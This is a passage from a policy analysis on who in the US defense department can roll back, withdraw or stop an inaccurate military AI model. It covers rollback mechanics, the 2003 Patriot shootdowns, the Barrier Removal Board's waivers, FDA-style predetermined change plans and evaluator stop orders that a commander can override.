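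These authorities also review software that affects flight. The detector's model only draws boxes on an analyst's screen, and errors in those boxes don't make the drone less safe to fly. If the model steered the drone, a change to it could need a new airworthiness approval.

The armed services' weapon-safety boards review munitions, including the software that controls arming and firing, before troops handle them. The department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a mishap broadly enough to include any unintended death or damage. A loitering munition that mistook a friendly truck for an enemy tank could therefore be a safety hazard, and a board could refuse to approve the update that caused the error. The board would have a weaker case against the detector, because an analyst and a commander make decisions after a false detection and before any strike. A missed truck would rarely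 count as a mishap.

The Army has two further procedures. The first, materiel release, is governed by Army Regulation 770-3 and requires an official to certify that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before the Army issues it to units. Suitability depends partly on test results, so this certification covers performance. But refusing to release new equipment doesn't recall what units already have.

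Under Army Regulation 750-6, the Army can use a safety-of-use message to tell every unit to inspect a piece of fielded equipment, limit its use or stop using it. The message applies as soon as units receive it, and a similar one covers aircraft. These messages exist to deal with hazards to people and equipment. If the Army could also use them for accuracy problems, they would be a very effective way to withdraw an inaccurate model.

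### Officials who can act for any reason

The remaining powers can be used without a security or safety finding. The program manager controls which version the program distributes and can restore an older one. The decision authority can direct the manager to restore an older version, or can halt further deployment. The Department of Defense requires its under secretary for acquisition, when acting as decision authority, to consider operational test reports when deciding about a program's risks, but it does not require the under secretary to take a system out of use after a bad report.

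A combatant commander can stop using the model immediately, but only within the command. The Secretary has authority over the whole department under Title 10 and can order a withdrawal for any lawful reason. Compliance can take months; when the department excluded Anthropic's products in 2026, it allowed 180 days to remove them. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it for its own reasons.

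Most of these rules set no deadline, so the speeds in the table are estimates.

| Who | Source of power | What sets it off | Likely speed | Does it cover a secure but inaccurate model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorizing official | Pentagon cybersecurity instruction | Unacceptable risk, mainly to security | Same day | Arguable |
| Airworthiness authority | Pentagon policy and service rules | Aircraft unsafe to fly | Hours to days | Only if the model affects flight |
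| Weapon-safety board | Service rules and safety standard | Risk of an accident | Weeks, usually before release | Possibly, if the model controls a weapon |
| Army safety officials | Army regulations | Hazard to people or equipment | Hours to days | Rarely |
| Program manager | Control of the program's configuration | Any technical reason | Minutes to weeks | Yes |
| Decision authority | Acquisition rules | Any program risk | Days to months | Yes |
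| Combatant commander | Title 10 | Any operational reason | At once | Yes, within the command |
| Secretary | Title 10 | Any lawful reason | Order at once, compliance in up to months | Yes |

Officials with specialized powers have a defined job and staff who look for particular hazards. The people in the last four rows can act on inaccuracy, but they have many other responsibilities, and no one has a specific duty to stop an inaccurate model from running.

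### What it takes to restore an earlier version

Rollback means replacing the current version of a model with an earlier one. It is the quickest remedy for a bad update because the earlier version already exists. In its AI manual, the Department of Defense tells testers to support three related safeguards:

- **Alerts** warn people that the model may be performing badly. The detector might send one if it suddenly drew far fewer boxes per image, although that could also mean there were fewer vehicles.
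- **Disengagement** switches off the model or the function that depends on it. Analysts would then search the images without boxes.
- **Reversion** restores an earlier version or puts the system into a "safer" mode. The detector might show only the boxes it was most confident about, which would reduce false alarms but miss more vehicles.

The manual also asks testers to evaluate whether a system is "governable," which includes the ability to deactivate it if it shows unintended behavior. So a program has to consider how to turn off its model, but the manual doesn't specify who should decide to do it.

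To roll back the detector, the program must keep the old model, the software that prepares images for it, the settings that determine when it draws a box, and the libraries it runs on. If version 6 expects images at one resolution and the drones now send another, it could perform worse than it did before. Its output also has to work with the map display that shows the boxes, and that display may have changed since version 6 was last used.

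Somebody must then choose which version to restore. A "known-good baseline" is a version with recorded test results that apply to the present use. The version from the initial test has the best evidence, but that evidence may come from another theater. Version 6 is more recent, but perhaps nobody tested it thoroughly. The manual requires test plans to track changes through data and model versioning, which helps match each result to the version that produced it.

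In September 2026, the Department of War added a broader rule that its developers must test software against a set of security and resilience requirements, including ones for rollback and recovery. A program could comply by showing that it can restore the old software in ten minutes, without showing that the old software works well.

### When rollback fails

Rollback can undo a bad update but usually not drift. Suppose the current detector finds only 164 of 200 vehicles in desert images, and the program office runs the version from the initial test on the same images. If the old version finds 178, an update probably caused much of the problem, and restoring the old version would help. If the old version finds 163, the desert is the problem and rollback wouldn't help, so the program would have to retrain the model or stop using it there.

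This check takes little work once analysts have labelled the images, but it is possible only if the program has kept the old version in working order. A program that stores just the latest two versions might find that both have the same fault.

The old version may also have a security flaw that the company has since fixed. The authorizing official would then have to choose between an accurate version with a known vulnerability and a secure version that misses trucks. The same problem could arise if an older version couldn't run on an updated operating system.

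An update can also help one command and hurt another. If the current version works better than the previous one over farmland but worse over desert, rolling it back for both commands would reduce errors over desert and increase them over farmland. Running a different version in each theater would avoid this, but testers would then have to monitor two versions.

Rollback doesn't remove the mistakes the model has already made. Boxes from the bad version may remain in a database, and analysts may have used them to plan upcoming strikes. The program needs a record of which version drew each box so that someone can find and recheck the bad version's boxes.

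### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software classified targets using rules written by engineers, not a model trained on data. The case is still a useful precedent because the software's automatic judgments were wrong, the system was badly needed, and people had to decide what to do about it during a war.

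On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the plane for an enemy missile.

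Nobody withdrew the Patriot, which was the coalition's main defense against the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing at its forces. The operational chain of command restricted its use. Accounts of the Hornet shootdown describe a unit that kept its launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was still set to engage automatically.

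It is hard to tell from public accounts who first ordered the launchers onto standby, or how far that was a response to the loss of the Tornado. Commanders had only early reports at the time. A second fatal shootdown occurred ten days after the first, despite any precautions they took.

The formal inquiries took much longer. In May 2004 a British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of focusing on the threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

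In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot study, which found that the system had performed well against ballistic missiles but operated too automatically for the conditions in Iraq. The Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook only one in 4,000 of those flights for a missile would produce about ten false targets, more than the number of real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control.

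The board also found that the Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. So the military had evidence of a serious weakness before anyone died, but no official had to act on it. The same could easily happen when a model's accuracy falls below a benchmark.

### A withdrawal, step by step

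Suppose one command uses the vehicle detector over desert and another uses it over farmland. Both get the same version from the same program office. A plausible withdrawal would go like this:

1. **An analyst complains.** An analyst in the desert command notices that the detector keeps missing trucks and tells a supervisor. The process can stall here if the analyst simply stops using the detector and doesn't tell anyone why.

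2. **The desert commander restricts it.** Within hours, the commander forbids analysts to rely on the detector when they decide that a road is empty. This protects the desert command, but the farmland command may not even hear about it. The commander's problem is now less urgent, so the command may also put less effort into reporting it.

3. **The program manager asks for evidence.** The office needs labelled images, but the desert command's analysts are busy, and the company's engineers may not have clearance to see the images. A small sample may also leave people arguing about whether recall has really fallen below the floor.

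4. **The program office looks for the cause.** It runs old and new versions on the same images. This might take a day if the office has kept the old versions, or weeks if it has to ask the company for them. Meanwhile, the company may release version 8 and say that it fixes the problem, and the office has to start measuring again.

5. **The manager rolls back a bad update.** If an earlier version works better, the manager can restore it. The authorizing official may need to approve that version again. Network staff then have to install it, and they may not work for either command. In June 2026 Davies ordered the combatant commands to move their common-use networks to the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to Bennet (2026), in *DOW CIO Kirsten Davies Mandates Combatant Command IT Asset Transition to DISA*.

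6. **The commands disagree about drift.** If no earlier version works in the desert, rollback won't help. The desert command wants the detector withdrawn until the company retrains it. The farmland command still finds it useful and wants to keep it. The manager could disable it only in the desert, which would be a sensible compromise if the fault really is limited to the desert.

7. **Testers investigate.** If there are signs that the detector is also failing over farmland, the service test agency can run a follow-on test, and the Director can report on it if the detector is on the oversight list. Planning, funding and running the test could take months. An unfavorable report would put pressure on the manager, but it wouldn't switch the detector off.

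8. **The decision authority rules.** The decision authority can direct the manager to disable the detector everywhere. If the program runs it from a central server, that ends its use in both commands. If the farmland command has its own installed copy, its commander may object that the acquisition official doesn't control military operations.

9. **The Secretary settles the dispute.** The decision authority and the two commanders have no common superior below the Secretary, except for the deputy acting on the Secretary's behalf. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can advise but doesn't command them. A single order from the Secretary would bind everybody.

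A careful program manager could finish at the fifth step within a few days. A dispute that went to the Secretary might take months, and with monthly releases the detector would have changed several times before the decision. Most disputes probably wouldn't get that far, because neither commander would want to take up the Secretary's time with one detector, and the farmland command would keep using it.

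The process would be much shorter for a security flaw. If somebody found that an enemy could use the detector to enter the network, the authorizing official could revoke its authorization the same day. If one authorization covered both commands, both would have to stop using the detector, and the farmland commander would have to take any objection to that official.

Even this path can be slow. Each service, agency or command appoints its own authorizing officials, so the two commands might be relying on separate authorizations, and the right official can be hard to find. *Outpaced*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends that federal organizations publish their authorizing officials' responsibilities so that programs can find one with time to evaluate a system. Still, once the desert command finds the right official for a security flaw, that person clearly has the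 power to act, whereas for missed trucks the command would first have to work out whose job it was.

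## Should re-evaluation be waivable, and should evaluators be able to stop use?

Officials should probably be able to waive a re-evaluation, but only for a limited time and with a written reason. The Pentagon board that can waive most of these rules has no published requirement for either. Giving evaluators unrestricted power to stop use would be risky, because they know how often a model is wrong but not what a unit would do without it. It would be safer to let them block a new version while the old one still works, or order a stop that a commander can override in writing.

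### The Barrier Removal Board

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board." The board meets monthly, can waive requirements that aren't in statute, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate. Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war."

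In the strategy, Hegseth didn't name the Board's members or say what an applicant must show, how long a waiver lasts, or whether testers may object. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he called the Board a "barrier removal SWAT team" inside the under secretary's office, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the department now treats barriers, including those in testing, as "operational risks." The under secretary, Emil Michael, also supervises the AI office, so a request from that office to waive a test of Maven would go from one part of his organization to another.

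There appears to be no public record of the Board waiving a specific requirement. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has removed many non-statutory barriers to AI over 18 months, which they call long overdue, but they give no example of a waived test. The Board may have waived a great deal of testing or none.

The written policy of at least one civilian department goes further. An updated policy at the Department of Homeland Security lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the provision alarmed experts. It does at least make one identifiable official responsible for each waiver.

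### What the Board could set aside

Since the Board can waive policy but not law, it could waive nearly everything that would make someone test the vehicle detector again. That includes the program manager's duty to write trigger criteria, the monitoring plan, the follow-on test itself, and the rule that testers withhold some data from the developer. It also includes the performance benchmarks that the department required for AI-enabled software in September 2026.

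The Board might also be able to waive the tests that an autonomous weapon needs after each change, which the Deputy Secretary's waiver doesn't cover. Congress would probably learn of such a waiver, because the law requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the autonomous-weapons directive.

The Board could remove only the policy requirement to hold a follow-on test. It can't take away the Director's legal right to see test data and report on them. If the Director had designated the detector a major program, the Board also couldn't let an operational test go ahead on a plan the Director had rejected.

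Congress has added one duty, outside the Board's control, to evaluate AI already in use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a team led by the AI office to develop a standard way of assessing models by June 2027, and the department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Congress set no minimum level of performance. A system also counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the department wouldn't have to assess the detector under this law if only 300 analysts used it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

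President Trump's Memorandum 11 also limits the Board slightly. It requires "rigorous security and functionality measures," including testing and evaluation, across the national security agencies. A Pentagon board presumably can't overrule the president, even though the memorandum isn't a statute. But the requirement is so general that the Board could waive any particular test and argue that the remaining measures were rigorous enough.

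### The case for waivers

Delaying an update for a test doesn't keep troops safe in the meantime, because they go on using the old version with all its faults. Suppose the vehicle detector's drones fly over 100 vehicles a day, or 6,000 in 60 days. The current version misses 10% of them. The new version probably misses only 6%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a fault and misses 20%. If units wait 60 days for a full test, the expected number of missed vehicles is:

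6,000 × 0.10 = 600

If the Board waives the test and units switch at once, the expected number is:

6,000 × (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 444

On average, then, the waiver prevents 156 missed vehicles, some of which might have been about to fire on American troops. With these miss rates, switching at once leads to fewer misses on average unless the chance of a fault is above about 29%.

The enemy may also change how it disguises its vehicles before a slow test ends, and an enemy that tests less can field new models sooner. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." That principle is easier to defend for software like this than for a ship that will serve for 30 years.

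The old version's test results may also be less informative than they seem. If the detector's performance has drifted since its initial test, the department doesn't know how well either model performs now, and the newer one was at least trained on more recent data. Some rules also fit badly, since a requirement written for a missile may make little sense for a language model. Rewriting a Pentagon instruction can take years, whereas the Board meets every month.

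### The case against them

Critics object that the Board reverses the burden of proof. Normally a test requirement applies to every program, and a program that wants to skip the test has to explain why. When the department's leaders call testing a blocker, each requirement becomes negotiable, and testers have to defend it before a board that exists to remove it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, similarly argues that under the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of commercial models, oversight has to be "justified, negotiated, and then defended operationally" after staff have started using the tool. Tillipman identifies Hegseth's strategy as the source of both the demand and the treatment of governance as a barrier.

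To grant waivers sensibly, the Board also needs advice from people who can tell an important test from a pointless one. The vacancies that Oliverio reported in the department's responsible-AI office suggest that it is short of such people. In May 2026 the department raised the number of leading AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it didn't expand its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

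The averages in the detector example also don't show how badly a waiver can turn out. There is a one in ten chance that the new version is faulty, and units would then miss 1,200 vehicles in 60 days. A commander could reasonably prefer a predictable 600 misses to that risk, especially if the fault would affect every unit at once.

The weakest part of the argument for waivers is that it compares no test with a slow one. Suppose testers run a three-day automated check that catches four faulty versions in five and never rejects a good one:

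| Policy | Expected misses in 60 days |
| --- | --- |
| Full 60-day test first | 600 |
| Immediate release under a waiver | 444 |
| Three-day check, then release if it passes | 406 |

The quick check is better than both alternatives, though its advantage would be smaller in practice because a real check would sometimes reject a good version. GAO recommends this kind of iterative testing, with continuing input from users. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* similarly lists an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new capabilities. A waiver makes more sense for the slow test than for the quick one.

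Waiving tests may not save much time. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its lead AI projects, even though the Board was supposed to be removing obstacles. The cause isn't public, so this is only weak evidence that something other than testing was slowing the projects.

### What evidence would settle the argument

The most useful number would be the share of updates that perform worse than the versions they replace. The department could estimate it by fully testing a random sample of the versions it released under waivers. If two out of 50 were worse, the Board's critics would have a weak case, but if 20 out of 50 were worse by as much as in the detector example, waivers would be doing more harm than waiting for a full test.

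It would also help to know how much of the delay comes from testing. If testing a model takes four days and contract negotiations take 40, waiving the test saves little time.

Part of this evidence could come from the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026. Under section 1512, the AI office would measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI on shared platforms. Under section 1501, the department would track incidents, including cases in which a system could foreseeably have caused serious harm but didn't. Together, the two sets of records would show how long tests take and what failures result from skipping them. But the annual report required by section 1512 covers only progress toward the goal of deploying models within 30 days, and the final act may differ from this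 draft.

### Should an evaluator be able to stop use?

Nobody currently has a specific duty to stop the use of a secure but inaccurate model, and the people who could stop it often depend on the model themselves. But an evaluator, such as the head of a service test agency, didn't buy the detector, doesn't use it, and could switch it off without admitting a mistake.

But a commander is responsible for the mission and for the lives of the troops. If an evaluator in another country switched off the detector and a convoy then drove into an ambush, the commander would have to answer for someone else's decision. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would preserve existing command responsibility for the use of force and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending it. The bill wouldn't prevent an evaluator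 from withdrawing a model, but it would make doing so during an operation awkward.

Evaluators and commanders would also tend to make different mistakes. People blame an evaluator for a bad model that stayed in use but rarely find out about a good one that the evaluator stopped, so evaluators tend to be cautious. A commander sees the model's benefits every day and may never learn what it missed, and so may keep using a bad one.

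A simple calculation shows what each of them knows. Let *p* be the probability that the model has really fallen below its required performance. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly continuing to use it and *S* the cost of wrongly stopping. Stopping is the better choice if:

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*)

In the earlier desert sample, where the model found 164 of 200 vehicles and the floor was 0.85, *p* is roughly 0.85 to 0.9. If a wrong stop would do three times as much harm as a wrong continuation, the threshold is 0.75 and the evaluator should stop the model. If it would do 19 times as much harm, perhaps because a raid is under way and nobody else can search the images, the threshold is 0.95 and the unit should keep using it. A detector that finds 82% of vehicles may still be much better than tired analysts with no detector. The evaluator can judge *p* better than the commander, who knows more about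 *S* and *C*.

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude suggests that a sudden stop can be very disruptive. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. After the Pentagon itself ordered the removal of Anthropic's products, it allowed for exemptions, and a contracts lawyer told Firstpost to expect "a flurry of waiver requests." That order concerned a supplier rather than a test result, but an evaluator's stop order would probably face the same pressure for exceptions.

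Evaluators would also need enough expert staff to use the power well. Military Times reported that officers in the Director's shrunken office pointed to gaps in their electronic warfare expertise. An evaluator who didn't understand jamming could blame the detector for a fault in the drone's video link.

These problems are much smaller if the evaluator can only block a new version. Units keep the old one, so if the decision is wrong, they lose an improvement but still have the tool they rely on. The exception is an urgent fix. If the enemy's netting had made the current detector nearly useless, blocking its replacement would leave units about as badly off as switching the detector off.

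### Approval that expires

One compromise is to make a unit's permission to use a model expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The Pentagon has long done this for cybersecurity, where an authorization to operate has traditionally lasted no more than three years. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would require timelines for periodically re-evaluating approved systems, as well as safeguards for systems with only temporary permission. It wouldn't require permission to lapse if a review is late.

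The detector's approval might last 12 months and cover only farmland. To renew it, the program manager would have to provide recent results on, say, 800 labelled vehicles. At present the detector stays in use even if the manager never pays for the labels. With an expiry date, it would go out of use unless the manager paid for them, which would be a strong reason to pay.

Expiry dates are fixed regardless of events. If the company released a new model every month, it would replace the model about 12 times before the first annual renewal, and the renewal date might fall in the middle of an offensive. Renewals could also become a formality, because reviewers would have to decide about three every two working days if each of the department's 378 reported AI uses needed one every year. Shorter approvals for the most dangerous uses and longer ones for office software would make better use of reviewers'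 time.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical AI, such as software that looks for tumors in scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

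In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on scans from more hospitals. For each change, it sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will roll out the update and inform users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, as long as each new version passes the agreed tests. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the tumor software to look for broken bones, needs the usual review.

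A plan for the detector might let the company retrain it every month on more images of the same kinds of vehicle from the same drones. Each version would have to find at least 90% of the vehicles in fresh held-out images. To guard against gradual decline, its recall in any one terrain could be no more than five percentage points below that of the version the evaluators originally approved. A version that passed could be fielded the same day, but one that began to nominate targets would need a new review however well it scored.

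The House draft comes close to this idea. It would require procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or the conditions of use, but it lets the Pentagon decide what those procedures are.

Medicine differs from war in two important ways. The FDA is independent of both the company that makes a device and the hospital that uses it. The detector's decision authority lacks that independence, so the test agency should also have to approve the plan. Doctors can often find out later whether the software was right, for instance from a biopsy, while an army may never find out what was under the trees. An advance plan therefore works better for updates than for drift. It would need to include regular measurement in the field and a rule for what happens if the results are poor.

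This compromise reduces the need for waivers more than the other three do, because it takes place before there is time pressure, and good updates don't have to wait for a meeting afterwards.

### A stop order that a commander can override

An evaluator could also be allowed to order a stop, which the commander could reject in writing. Nobody appears to have adopted this for military AI, but parts of it exist elsewhere. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, an official of suitable rank must formally accept a serious hazard, and a representative of the users must agree. In Memorandum 11, the White House requires agency heads to report, personally and in writing, each waiver of its rule on ending suppliers' contracts.

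Suppose the test agency found that the detector was missing too many trucks in the desert and ordered analysts there to stop using it. The desert commander could sign an override that let them use it for 14 more days to count traffic, but not to declare a road empty. The test agency and the Director would get copies, and the farmland command would learn about the fault from them. If the commander did nothing, the detector would be turned off.

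This arrangement uses what each side knows. The evaluator decides whether the evidence is bad enough to interrupt normal use, and the commander decides whether the mission justifies the risk. It also leaves a record that would help investigators if something went wrong.

Commanders might sign overrides out of habit. It would help to have each override expire after a short time and to require the commander to sign it personally. Evaluators might also issue too many orders because they knew commanders could reject them. If commanders overrode nine orders out of ten, either the evaluators were applying too strict a standard or the commanders had stopped reading the evidence. An outsider could review a sample of the cases to find out which.

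### Reporting to Congress

The Director already reports to Congress by law, and a similar requirement could cover waivers and stop orders. Under the House draft, the Secretary would report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted, suspended or sent for more review. These reports would come from the Secretary, so an evaluator who disagreed with a decision would still need a separate way to tell Congress.

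This would do little for anyone using the detector in the desert. By the time Congress received a report, the company might have released six more versions. Congress is better at noticing patterns, such as a service that never suspends anything, and it can respond by cutting a program's funding or changing the law.

Reports also have less effect when fewer people can read them. The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), so outside experts can't point out what lawmakers have missed.

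The department must notify Congress when it waives the autonomous-weapons directive, but there is no equivalent requirement when the Barrier Removal Board waives a retest of the detector. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that, for autonomous weapons, the department should also tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected and send regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Congress could close the gap by applying these rules to the Board. The Board could still work quickly, and Congress would have a list of the tests the Board had waived.
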